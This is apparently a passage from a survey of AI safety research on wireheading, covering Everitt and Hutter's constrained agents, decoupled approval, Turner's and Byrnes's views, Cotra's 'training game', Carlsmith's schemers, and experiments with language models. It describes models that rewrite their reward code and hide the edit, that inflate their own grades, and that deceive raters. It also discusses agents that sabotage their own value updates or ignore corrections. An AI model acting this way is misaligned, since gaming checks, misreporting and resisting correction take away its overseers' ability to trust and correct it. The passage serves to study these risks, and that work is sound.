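In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studies agents that manipulate how they acquire new values. He argues that designers can fully solve the problem for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, although nobody yet knew how to build general agents of this kind. Everitt and Hutter adapted a principle from this work: an agent should not expect its own action to shift its beliefs about its goal in any particular direction.

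Their setting is a single decision by an ideal planner. The agent acts, and a judge who knows the true utility function looks at the resulting state and gives an inner reward. This passes through the agent's sensors, which may alter it, and the agent sees only the resulting reward signal r. It uses two sets of probabilities:

- B(r | s) is the probability that the signal will be r in state s.
- C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility function assigns r to state s.

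A planner that treats the signal as evidence would naturally rate an action by

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

where the sum runs over states, signals and utility functions. Everitt and Hutter prove that this is exactly the expected reward signal. After receiving r, the agent rules out every utility function that does not assign r to the current state. All the remaining functions assign r, so r is also its estimate of how good the state is, even if it rigged the sensor itself. An agent can thus treat reward as evidence and still behave exactly like a reward maximiser, because it takes every signal at face value.

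In their chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to the true utility function, under which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to a function under which a loss is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both.

| Plan | Signal the agent expects | Value without a constraint | Value with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
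| Lose, honest sensor | −1 with probability 2/3, otherwise 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | 1 | Not allowed |

Without a constraint, the agent loses on purpose, fixes its sensor at 1, and takes the signal as proof that the true utility function favours losing. Everitt and Hutter's constraint allows an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every signal r, in every state s the action might lead to. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will see r in state s, and C(r | s) is the probability of r given its beliefs about its goal. The constraint rules out losing with the rigged sensor because B(1 | s) is 1 and C(1 | s) is only 1/3.

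For the permitted actions, the value reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

The agent's calculation no longer includes the signal, so the agent tries to bring about states that are good by its current estimate of the goal. It can still learn from the signal it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge: deciding to look shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Rigging the sensor is like looking while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

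An agent that maximised its latest estimate of the goal at every step would also avoid wireheading, but it would have the same reason to stop learning as the realistic agent. The constrained agent has no such reason, because its value function already uses the beliefs it will have after the signal arrives.

The designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering, since the test only compares two of the agent's own probabilities. However, the test doesn't guarantee an accurate sensor. A sensor stuck at 0 passes in the neutral position, where an accurate one would also show 0. If the two utility functions were equally likely, a sensor that reversed the sign of every reward would also pass after a loss, because 1 and −1 would remain equally likely. The agent would then conclude that losing was good. Everitt and Hutter accept that their agent may falsify its signal by accident. They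 expect this to be rare, because tampering usually takes effort and the agent gains nothing from it. They also expect the agent to prefer being better informed about its goal, and altering a signal can never make it more informative.

Everitt and Hutter tested the design in a toy model with 20 states, ten possible utility functions and signals from −3 to 3. In each state the sensor was honest, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. The reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states with an honest sensor. That agent had worked out the probabilities of the ten utility functions from two states where the designers knew the sensor was honest. The theory and the test both cover only one action followed by one reward, and they leave longer sequences to future work.

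### Asking the user

Another approach, direct learning, removes the implemented reward function from the agent's objective. The agent instead maximises the intended reward, which it never observes, and treats whatever the user provides as evidence about that reward. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed one such design, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the evidence is the user's behaviour.

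A direct learner cannot tamper with the reward function it is trying to maximise, because that function is a fact about the user. It could still influence the evidence about that function. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those for current-reward-function agents, its only possible instrumental goal for the user's data is to make the data more informative about the intended reward. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible. If there is also an untrustworthy source of corrections, it learns nothing from that source.

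Wanting more information can make an agent dangerous. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about their preferences. The answers might be honest and useful, so the agent's objective would give it no reason to avoid the interrogation unless it already believed that the user objected.

The agent can also ignore a correction it considers uninformative. Suppose a robot is 90 per cent sure that its user wants diamonds, and the user tells it to collect rocks. If the robot assumes that users say what they want 95 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule raises the probability of rocks from 10 to about 68 per cent, and the robot changes its plan. If it assumes that they do this only 60 per cent of the time, the probability rises to about 14 per cent, and it keeps collecting diamonds. This is the right response if the user is that unreliable. If the designers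 set this estimate too low, the robot will disregard good instructions even though it is trying to do what the user wants.

Counterfactual reward functions are meant to remove the need to estimate the user's reliability. The designers choose a fixed "safe" policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent then maximises the reward function that would have been installed if it had followed the safe policy, whatever it actually does. It cannot gain by manipulating the user, because the user in the imagined scenario never encountered the manipulation. If users update reward functions by the same stable process in both scenarios, the agent can learn from experience how that process works.

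A counterfactual agent's only remaining instrumental goal may be to make the actual reward function more informative about the one in the imagined scenario. The agent may therefore also ignore a correction. Suppose a robot scratches the diamonds it carries, and the user notices and adds a penalty for scratches. In the imagined scenario, the robot follows the safe policy and stands beside the user without scratching anything, so the user never adds the penalty and the robot's objective doesn't include it.

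Both designs have an advantage over agents that ignore future changes to their reward function. An agent that is unsure what its user will want can prepare for several possibilities, which may make it more careful about side effects.

### Feedback on a different action

Learning algorithms, unlike ideal planners, usually receive feedback only on what they have just done. If an action corrupts the feedback, the algorithm never gets an accurate assessment of that action. Researchers study this problem using corrupt-reward decision processes, which are Markov decision processes where a state-dependent corruption function may alter the reward before the agent sees it.

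*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) extends this model to other kinds of feedback and describes a simulated 3D world built on the same idea. In one task, the agent has to collect apples. Its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks along one axis, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the feedback until the next value is written, while moving the other shifts every later reading too. The researchers judge the agent by a separate true reward that it cannot tamper with, so they can tell whether it has collected apples or only moved the blocks.

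*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to learn under these conditions. The feedback is approval, a supervisor's score for how good an action would be, including its later consequences. At each step the policy produces two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. The algorithm then adjusts the policy only for the action the agent asked about.

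Suppose a policy chooses each of two actions half the time. Working has an approval of 1, and pressing a button has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the feedback on that step.

| Action being scored | Ordinary feedback | Average feedback when decoupled |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 6 |
| Press the button | 10 | 5 |

With ordinary feedback, pressing the button scores 10 and working scores 1, so the algorithm learns to press. With decoupled feedback, a question about working gets 1 if the agent worked and 11 if it pressed, while a question about pressing gets 0 or 10. If the agent works and presses equally often, these average 6 and 5. The button raises both averages equally, so working stays ahead by 1 however often the agent presses. Uesato and colleagues prove that for policy gradients, a standard method of adjusting a policy, the average update is the same as it would be without corruption.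 The supervisor doesn't need to recognise tampering for this to work.

In experiments in REALab, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while decoupled algorithms avoided tampering and still did the task well. Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, but this version needs a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. Without this correction, the algorithm can end up tampering.

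The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about. Suppose the button added 10 only to answers about pressing the button. If the agent pressed with probability p, pressing would score 10p on average and working would still score 1. Once p exceeded 0.1, the algorithm would favour pressing, which would raise p further. A manipulated supervisor could easily create the same problem by coming to approve specifically of the manipulation. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic forms of corruption. Their theory also assumes that the supervisor can judge long-term consequences accurately, which would be hard for complicated tasks.

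Decoupling changes which behaviour the algorithm reinforces, but it doesn't give the agent a belief that its feedback is evidence, or a preference for leaving the blocks where they give accurate feedback. A trained policy might leave the blocks alone only because training never made moving them more likely.

### Who supplies the link between evidence and goal?

An agent can learn its goal from evidence only if something specifies how the evidence relates to the goal, and the designers have to supply at least part of that specification. Everitt and colleagues explain that a direct learner cannot learn how a user's words relate to the intended reward from experience, because it would need examples of both and never observes the intended reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving the relationship from the assumption that the user acts roughly rationally, and so is more likely to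 choose better actions. However, this assumption doesn't cover evidence that the agent has tampered with, since a manipulated user need not act rationally.

Value reinforcement learning requires less from designers, who need a set of candidate utility functions and some states in which the signal is known to be accurate. Everitt and Hutter note that if designers could specify how every sensor state alters the signal, they could tell the agent to maximise the inner reward directly. That would probably solve the wireheading problem, but Everitt and Hutter fear that writing such a specification would be too hard in most settings.

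A value learner's behaviour also depends on which utility functions it considers possible. One such function assigns value to a high reading in itself, even if the sensor is rigged. Every signal the agent receives is consistent with this function, so no observation can rule it out. If the function is among the candidates, the agent may rig its sensor because it thinks this could be what its designers want. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the function may start with such a low probability that it never affects the agent's choices. Designers could also exclude it by using only utility functions that ignore the state of the sensors, but they would then need to know which parts of the agent's model represent the sensors.

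This objection shows that an agent can sincerely pursue its designers' goal, as it understands that goal, and still tamper with its reward channel or reject their corrections. It doesn't show that the approach fails, since any agent that learns from evidence needs some starting assumptions. Everitt and colleagues propose a safeguard for when those assumptions are wrong. The agent learns from evidence but plans as if its learning process will never change, so it has no reason to stop the user from changing it. If learning goes badly, the user can replace the process with one that returns the current implemented reward function.

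### Could part of the agent wirehead?

Armstrong raised a different objection in the online essay *Superintelligence and wireheading*. Even if an agent's overall goal concerns the world, some of its parts may have goals of their own. He divides an imaginary agent into modules that interpret evidence, suggest plans, predict their results, rate those results and make the final decision. Suppose the decision module's task is to choose the plan with the highest rating, and it becomes very good at predicting what the rating module will do. It might start choosing actions that lead to artificially high ratings later, such as having the rating module rewired. It would then want to protect the rewired module to keep the ratings high.

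A critical reply published with the essay asks why anyone would train the decision module to care about future ratings, when its job is to make the current decision well. It also questions whether the other modules would try to gain resources for themselves, because the rating module would have to evaluate any plan to do so. The reply acknowledges that systems without reinforcement learning can have real analogues of wireheading, but says that a productive discussion would need much more precise claims.

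The disagreement depends on whether the decision module is trained to maximise the rating at each step or the total over all steps. Suppose an honest plan is rated 5 at each of ten steps, while another plan is rated 3 at the first step but rewires the rating module to return 10 at each of the other nine. A decision module trained to pick the best-rated plan at each step chooses the honest one, because 5 is more than 3, but one trained to maximise the total chooses the rewiring, which brings 93 instead of 50. In the second case, the rating module is the decision module's reward channel, and the decision module is a reward maximiser inside an agent designed not to be one. Armstrong's objection is therefore strongest for agents whose parts are trained on long-run scores, and designers cannot rule it out by inspecting only the utility function they wrote for the whole agent.

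## Does training on reward produce an agent that wants reward?

Nobody writes a utility function for a trained neural network. Some researchers expect that capable networks trained on reward will often seek reward itself. Others mostly agree with them about how the learning algorithm works, but think they are confusing what it does with what the resulting policy wants.

### How reward changes a policy

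Developers usually train large language models on reward with policy-gradient methods. The policy π takes in the current state s and gives each available action a probability, which depends on the network's weights θ. After the agent takes action a at step t, the simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, changes the weights by this rule:

θ ← θ + α × Gₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here α is a step size and Gₜ is the return from step t onwards. The last term, the gradient, is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely in that state. PPO, a more elaborate method that developers have used to train language models, is based on the same idea.

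Suppose the office robot's policy has a single weight θ, and that it uses the mop with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and the cloth otherwise. If θ starts at 0, each has a probability of 0.5. The gradient after mopping is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a step size of 1, the result depends on the return as follows:

| Return after mopping | New value of θ | New probability of mopping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
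| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The return determines only how far the weight moves and in which direction. Developers usually subtract a typical return first, so that only better-than-usual results make an action more likely.

The return goes to the learning algorithm, and the robot's policy receives only camera pictures. If an engineer stops the learning after a return of 1 and removes the reward cable, the robot will keep choosing the mop 62 per cent of the time. Designers can give a policy its past rewards as an extra input, but the method doesn't require this.

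In a large network, the gradient changes every weight that affects the action's probability, so its effect depends on what the network was already computing. If the robot reaches for the mop because part of the network recognises stains, the update tends to strengthen the link between stains and mopping. If it mops because it predicts that mopping will score well, the update tends to strengthen the influence of such predictions. The rule and the return are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the formula alone which kind of robot training produces.

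On average, small updates of this kind raise the policy's expected return. This makes it reasonable to say that the algorithm optimises for reward, but does not show whether the policy does.

### Turner's case against reward as the goal

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) uses this mechanism to argue against the common expectation that very capable policies will pursue reward. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. In the ten-step example, it would choose the forced signal with no tasks done over the cut channel with six tasks done. The definition covers only choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

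The essay makes three claims:

- Reward is not a trained policy's goal by definition.
- Reward functions do not represent goals.
- Trained systems will not primarily pursue the reward signal.

The claim about definitions is aimed at textbooks that introduce reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical signal. Turner, who wrote a doctorate on the theory of the subject, says he used to accept this view. Convergence theorems give it some support, because they state conditions under which an algorithm must arrive at the best possible policy. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with a value for every state and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world brings a reward of 1,000 and takes 20 steps to reach. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the trip is worth about 122 at the start, while staying at home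 with a reward of 1 per step is worth 10, so the resulting policy goes to get the drug.

But an agent that learns from experience can't accurately estimate the drug's value until it tries the drug. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so designers don't let agents explore like that, and the theorems then don't apply. He accepts that AIXI would wirehead, since it explicitly maximises reward, but knows of no reason to think that any trained system approaches AIXI in the limit.

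Many practitioners treat a reward of 1 for putting rubbish away as a statement of how good it is to have the rubbish put away. Turner says that reward functions don't represent goals, and that it is better to treat the reward as part of a reinforcement schedule, which strengthens the network's habits of noticing rubbish, approaching it and picking it up. This description fits reward shaping well, where designers give small rewards for useful steps that nobody values for their own sake, such as turning towards the mop cupboard. Theorists can and do define planners whose utility function is the reward, but Turner claims that training doesn't install that utility function in a policy.

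### Will the policy come to want the signal anyway?

Only the third claim, a prediction, bears directly on whether a trained policy would have preferences over the state of its reward channel. Turner offered several arguments for it.

One of Turner's arguments concerned early training. Suppose a robot learns to put rubbish away in a room with blue walls. Turner asked why anyone should expect training to reinforce the thought "if I put this away, I'll get reward" when nobody expects it to reinforce "if I put this away, I'll see a blue wall". If the robot's network starts out thinking about rubbish, training will reinforce those thoughts. By the time it understands that a button delivers its reward, it has long been making decisions for other reasons, so the discovery gives it no motive to press the button.

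Turner also argued that an agent that cares about tidiness would refuse to press the button. It would foresee that the reward would reinforce button-pressing, that it would come to care about the button, and that the rubbish would then stay on the floor. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues avoids installing a worthless utility function by the same reasoning. This reasoning requires the agent to foresee how the reward would change it. If a young agent hits the button by accident, the update will make it more likely to do so again. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

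A footnote to the essay quotes Turner's colleague Quintin Pope, who thinks an agent that refuses to press the button would probably still want to control it, to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. An agent could therefore have a strong preference about its reward channel without wanting reward.

The evidence from humans is mixed. Turner thinks that some people do care about reward for its own sake and that generally intelligent trained agents will too, but only as a secondary value. He also suspects that most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were very hungry. That would be a reward optimiser's choice if pleasure were the brain's reward signal, but Turner doubts that it is, so the example is only weak evidence for either side.

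### What Turner has changed

Turner has narrowed the essay's scope and withdrawn one of its arguments. The first version said that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy gradients in general. A policy gradient update changes the weights in whatever way makes the action more likely, which may create new computations that lead to the action instead of strengthening the old ones. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, in which the algorithm doesn't learn to predict what actions will lead to.

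The withdrawn argument concerns early training. Developers train a language model to predict a huge amount of text before they apply reinforcement learning. That text includes explanations of reward and many stories about machines that crave it. The model can therefore have thoughts about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and if those thoughts lead to successful actions, training can strengthen them. Turner had been picturing a robot that learned everything from scratch, and said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed pretrained language models.

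He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then. A model can know about reward in advance, and it may also have picked up the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward and act it out. Developers could also create a reward optimiser deliberately, perhaps just by telling a model to pursue reward. But he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one by itself, and he has proposed a test that could prove him wrong.

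Turner also denies that the many cases of models cheating on tests contradict his prediction, because a model that writes the expected answers into its program is gaming the specification without tampering with the reward signal. Even a model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X" in its reasoning might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AIs, or seeking reward as a means to something else. Such reasoning would count against his prediction only if the model wanted reward for its own sake.

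### Replies from planners and search

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "the agent's target". Critics advise naming the algorithm's target and the policy's target separately, just as biologists say that evolution selects for genetic fitness without implying that animals think about it. The claim that reinforcement learning maximises reward may then be correct about the algorithm. This distinction removes a verbal dispute but doesn't settle what trained policies will pursue.

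Another reply is that an instrumental interest in reward could become a final one. Both sides accept that a capable policy will probably value reward at least as a means to other things, and a means can become an end. For example, someone who takes out a phone to check for messages may after a few months reach for it with no purpose. Training might do the same to a policy, unless instrumental and final values arise in very different ways.

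Critics have also pointed to systems that search for reward directly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, combines a neural network that estimates how good a position is with a search through possible continuations. Given enough time, the search would reach the end of every line of play and replace the network's estimates with actual wins and losses. When programs of this type are ahead in Go, they give up territory to make victory safer, because the reward depends only on winning, not the margin. The critics conclude that such a program optimises its reward and that the network is merely a store of precomputed answers. Turner replied that AlphaZero's performance depends mostly on the learned estimates, and that the system might be pursuing something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning.

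AlphaZero has no preference about its reward channel on either reading, because its model covers only the game. It shows that a trained system can search for whatever its reward function scores highly, but not that such a system would take control of its reward signal.

A simpler example is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The language model does not need any information about the reward model. The combined system still selects high-scoring answers, including any that score well because of a flaw in the reward model. Whether "it" optimises reward depends on whether "it" means the language model or the whole system.

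The most direct challenge to Turner's restriction to model-free methods is that a model-free algorithm can produce a policy that tracks reward. If the left of two levers gives reward more often, a simple network with no memory and no input learns to pull it. If someone then swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one until much more training reverses the habit. The same algorithm can also train a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, with the levers swapped many times during training. Once training ends and its weights are fixed, this network still adapts to a new swap, pulling the wrong lever a few times before switching to the other.

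Such a policy might use Bayes' rule to decide when to switch levers. Suppose the good lever pays 70 per cent of the time and the bad one 30 per cent. Each failure to pay then multiplies the odds that the levers have been swapped by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. If the odds start at 1 to 50, four failures in a row raise them to about 30 to 50 and a fifth to about 69 to 50, so the policy should switch after the fifth. The training algorithm doesn't contain this calculation, but it rewarded policies that behave as if they performed it.

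This refutes the idea that a policy from a model-free algorithm can only have fixed habits. It doesn't show that the policy wants the number rather than the payout, because the two were always the same in training. If someone fed the network a false 1 after every pull, it would stay with a bad lever indefinitely, but that shows only that false input can mislead it. To seek out the false input, the network would need to learn that one of its own actions produces that input.

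### Byrnes's planner and its editor

Turner's note excludes model-based learners, which learn to predict the results of their actions and then plan. Steven Byrnes's essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, which Turner quotes, argues against expecting these learners to be much closer to the ideal reward maximiser.

Byrnes describes an agent that learns two things from experience, a model of the world and a value function that estimates how much reward various situations will lead to. It chooses plans that its value function rates highly. It can't use the true reward function to evaluate an imagined plan, because it only sees rewards for what has actually happened. He compares this to a planner whose desires (the value function) are edited by a "little demon" (the update rule). When a reward differs from what the planner's desires predicted, the demon moves the desires part of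 the way towards it. The demon doesn't understand the world and just adjusts the value of whatever the planner had in mind at the time.

The planner and the demon together form a system that tends towards higher reward, but the planner makes plans for the things it values. Those things might be food, friends or clean floors. They could include the reward signal, but only if the planner has a concept of it and the demon has attached value to that concept. Byrnes gives several reasons why this may happen only weakly:

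- **Timing.** The demon may give most of the credit to events slightly before an unexpected reward, and the signal itself arrives too late.
- **Finders keepers.** A child learns early that sweets bring a reward of 1 and comes to value them at 1. Later, the child learns that a certain brain signal accompanies the same reward. But the child's desires already predict the reward, so there is no difference to correct and the demon attaches no value to the idea of the signal.
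- **Priors.** The demon may find it easier to attach value to simple sensations than to abstract ideas such as "my reward signal".

Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, in which the agent wants more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, in which it cares about nothing else. He expects agents of this type to have the weak drive, and thinks almost all people have it.

In the ten-step example, a robot can prefer a higher signal without being a reward optimiser. Suppose its value function is the number of tasks done plus 0.1 times the total signal. It values six tasks with an intact channel at 6.6. If a visitor forces the signal to 10 while the robot completes the same six tasks, the value rises to 7, so the robot prefers the higher signal. But it values the forced signal with no tasks done at only 1, and the cut channel with six tasks done at 6, so it isn't a reward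 optimiser by Turner's definition. It would become one if the weight on the signal rose above 0.6. Turner and Byrnes both allow that trained agents may have some preference for reward, and disagree mainly with people who expect that preference to dominate.

Byrnes's account also explains why Cohen and colleagues reach a different conclusion. In their argument, the agent's goal is reward, whatever that turns out to be, so a new hypothesis about the source of its reward is also a new hypothesis about its goal. Byrnes's planner can fully accept such a hypothesis and still not act on it, because learning a fact changes its world model but not its desires. Byrnes's account applies to agents that plan with their present value function, and Cohen and colleagues' applies to agents that plan with a prediction of future rewards.

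Like the agent that guards the button, Byrnes's planner may have strong preferences about the demon. He expects it, by default, to sabotage the demon as soon as it can, because further edits would change what it wants. It might instead come to like the demon and want it to continue. People also accept some changes to what they want and resist others. Byrnes wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry to chocolate ice cream, but he would mind very much if something in his brain gradually made him stop loving his children.

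In a later essay, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes emphasises the demon's long-run effect more. The longer it works, the more closely the planner's desires match the reward function, including its mistakes. If part of the reward comes from human approval, the planner may learn to force people to approve. Wireheading is a special case of this. Suppose a robot gets reward whenever somebody presses a red button on the wall. It will probably come to want the button pressed, without wanting to open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind it. But if it ever short-circuited the wire and got the reward, the demon would start to make short-circuiting attractive.

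An agent can avoid such experiences on purpose, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. He expects agents with long-term aims to do this by default. For example, someone leading a disarmament project would refuse a drug that made them happy with the world as it is. But he doesn't think such resistance is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in what they want as they grow older. On his account, the update rule pulls the agent's desires towards the reward function, and the agent may try to stop this. Early in training, the agent probably lacks the understanding to resist.

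### Do reward-seekers score better?

The argument for expecting reward-seekers is that training keeps whatever scores well, and few motives lead to high scores as reliably as wanting a high score. This argument doesn't depend on any of these details about credit.

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), describes a company that trains a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks, with rewards based largely on human judgement. Alex becomes good at planning and learns how its own training works. Its human raters make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honesty. Training then pushes Alex to "play the training game", which means appearing safe and helpful while deceiving people whenever this earns more reward. Cotra concludes that AI takeover would be the most likely outcome if companies raced ahead, the training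 method scaled to very powerful models and safety efforts stayed basic. She adopts these assumptions as a starting point for discussion, not as a forecast.

The raters' mistakes matter because they let an agent get reward without doing its task honestly. Turner had answered an earlier form of the argument by noting that if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, selection for reward is equally strong selection for reaching the goal. That condition fails if raters reward a convincing false report on 10 tasks out of 100, where an honest report would earn nothing. An agent that wants to do its tasks honestly then scores 90 and one that wants reward scores 100, so training favours the reward-seeker. If the designers correct the raters' mistakes, both score 100 and this advantage disappears.

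Training on many kinds of task may also favour reward-seeking. If a model practises 100 kinds of task 50 times each, a habit that helps with only one kind gets reinforced at most 50 times. A general strategy of working out what will be rewarded and doing it could be reinforced 5,000 times, provided that learning on one task carries over to the others. Turner mentioned this possibility in 2022 but replied that the same training also selects for doing the rewarded activities.

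His more general objection was that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that care mainly about it. This shows that an agent selected for X does not necessarily pursue X, but it does not show that AI trained on reward will not pursue reward. The comparison is also weaker for language models than for early robots, because language models have a concept of reward before reward training starts, whereas our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have attached a desire to.

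### Other motives with the same record

Even a strong argument that training produces models that play the training game would not show that those models want reward for its own sake. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a training-gamer if it understands its training and aims at reward on the episode, which is roughly the period over which training pressures it to do well. Some training-gamers want reward for its own sake, while schemers seek it to help themselves or other AIs gain power later. Other models do well in training without playing the training game.

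Carlsmith estimates that if ordinary methods produced goal-directed models that understood their situation, there is about a 25 per cent chance that those models would be schemers. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so training could easily produce such a goal. But a schemer has to keep working out why good behaviour serves its long-term goal and checking for chances to defect. This extra reasoning could reduce its reward, and a model that simply wants reward doesn't need to do it.

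Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward-seeking is one of several closely related motives that training might produce. When an action gets high reward, training reinforces the patterns of thought behind it, and those patterns then influence the model that the company deploys. A model could do well in training by aiming at any step in this process. One model might want reward on the episode. Another might want a high return on each separate action, which amounts to the same thing if a single undiscounted reward arrives at the end of the episode. A third might want to be the model in use, and would sacrifice reward if that helped it stay in use. The article calls all of these models fitness-seekers, and says that training is far from certain to produce them.

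A policy may also have no single aim. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, which restates the theory behind the article, describes "kludges" of motives that happen to fit the training tasks, such as flattering users and writing expected answers into code. With the right set of habits, a kludge would earn all 100 rewards in the example above, including the 10 for false reports, so good scores cannot distinguish it from a reward-seeker. According to the restatement, the theory leaves out how models might change their own motives by reflecting on them, which could matter more than selection.

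### The predictions

These motives lead to different behaviour once a policy has options it never had in training. Suppose developers credibly offer a model control over the reward signal, but will withdraw the model from use if it accepts.

| What the policy pursues | Why it scores well in training | What it does with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The task earns reward | Declines, but may guard the channel to protect its values |
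| A kludge of habits | Each habit fits some of the tasks | Depends on which habits the offer triggers |
| Reward on the episode | It does whatever earns reward | Accepts and sets the signal to its maximum |
| Influence in deployment | High reward leads to deployment | Declines in order to stay in use |
| Long-term power | Deployment brings opportunities | Usually declines and waits for a better chance |

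Turner predicts that policies from ordinary training will mostly fall in the first two rows. Byrnes thinks most of these policies would also have a mild preference for reward, and expects it to grow if the agent ever tries controlling its reward directly. If the selection argument is right, more policies will fall in the last three rows as models become more capable and understand their training better, especially if raters keep making mistakes that a clever model can exploit.

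The behaviour of a policy in the third row also depends on which number it wants to be high. Redwood Research considers a model that wants the reward actually used to update its weights. If it found a bug that let it overwrite that value, it would use the bug even if its work failed every test and the recorded score stayed low. A model that wanted a high recorded score would behave differently, even though the two had performed the same in training.

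It is less clear what a reward-seeker does after training, when no reward arrives. It may act as though it might still be in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't, because a model that stopped seeking reward whenever it believed nobody was scoring it would sometimes have been wrong during training and lost reward. Or its other motives may take over as it becomes more confident that nobody is scoring it.

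Even the clearest prediction in the table, that a reward-seeker accepts the offer, depends on the model believing the offer. A reward-seeker might decline because it suspects that the developers will interrupt it and give it a low reward. Redwood Research adds that developers who train away every model that accepts may select for models that don't trust such offers or that want to stay in use. Those models would leave the reward channel alone during the test, just like a model that cares only about its task.

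## How do trained models behave when they can reach their reward channel?

Researchers have studied this question mainly in language models. In some experiments, models tampered with the reward channel. In others, they gamed the specification, and many experiments have only recorded what models write about reward. A model tampers if it rewrites its grader, the automated process that scores its work (such as a set of tests for a computer program). It games the specification if it copies the expected answers into its code. A model that writes about what its grader rewards may have done neither.

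### Access to the reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained an Anthropic language model on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating. In an early task, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to hide that it hadn't finished its work. The researchers then gave it a task it had never trained on, in which it could edit the code that computed its reward.

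A model trained on tasks where it could cheat in small ways rewrote its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent. In seven of those 45 trials, it also changed the testing code to hide the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times. Learning to cheat in small ways therefore made tampering more likely, although it remained rare.

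Turner cites this experiment to support his prediction that trained models won't primarily pursue the reward signal, but he puts the count at 8 in about 33,000 trials. That is close to the number of trials in which the model hid its edit, but the model edited its reward code in 45 trials overall. The higher count doesn't weaken his argument much, because the model still left its reward code alone in more than 99.8 per cent of trials. However, the low rate doesn't show that the model was indifferent to reward, because it may not have noticed the opportunity or may not have expected to gain from it.

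### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, made tampering much easier. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarise news articles in one sentence. There were three versions of the training:

- **Control:** the model answers, and an external score of the answer is its reward.
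- **Honest:** the model also grades its own answer from 0 to 1, but the external score is still its reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade is its reward.

An ideal planner in the Selfgrade version would always give itself the top grade. Africa and Ting prove this for any setting where tampering always brings a reward of 1 and honest work brings at most r < 1. A planner that works honestly for one step gives up at least 1 − r in reward, and it can't make up the loss later because tampering already brings the maximum on every later step.

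The trained models moved in the direction the theorem predicts. On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade version rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control version, both were about 0.20. Self-grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so overconfidence alone accounts for more than half of the inflation and control of the reward for roughly the remaining 0.37. On film reviews, inflation in the Selfgrade version was only about 0.20. The Honest version had almost no inflation on either arithmetic or reviews. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about 75 per cent of the answers right, so a model can tamper without abandoning its task.

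The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score badly, so part of the 0.55 may come from a mismatch between the two scales. The comparison between the Honest and Selfgrade versions is more reliable because both use the same scales and prompts.

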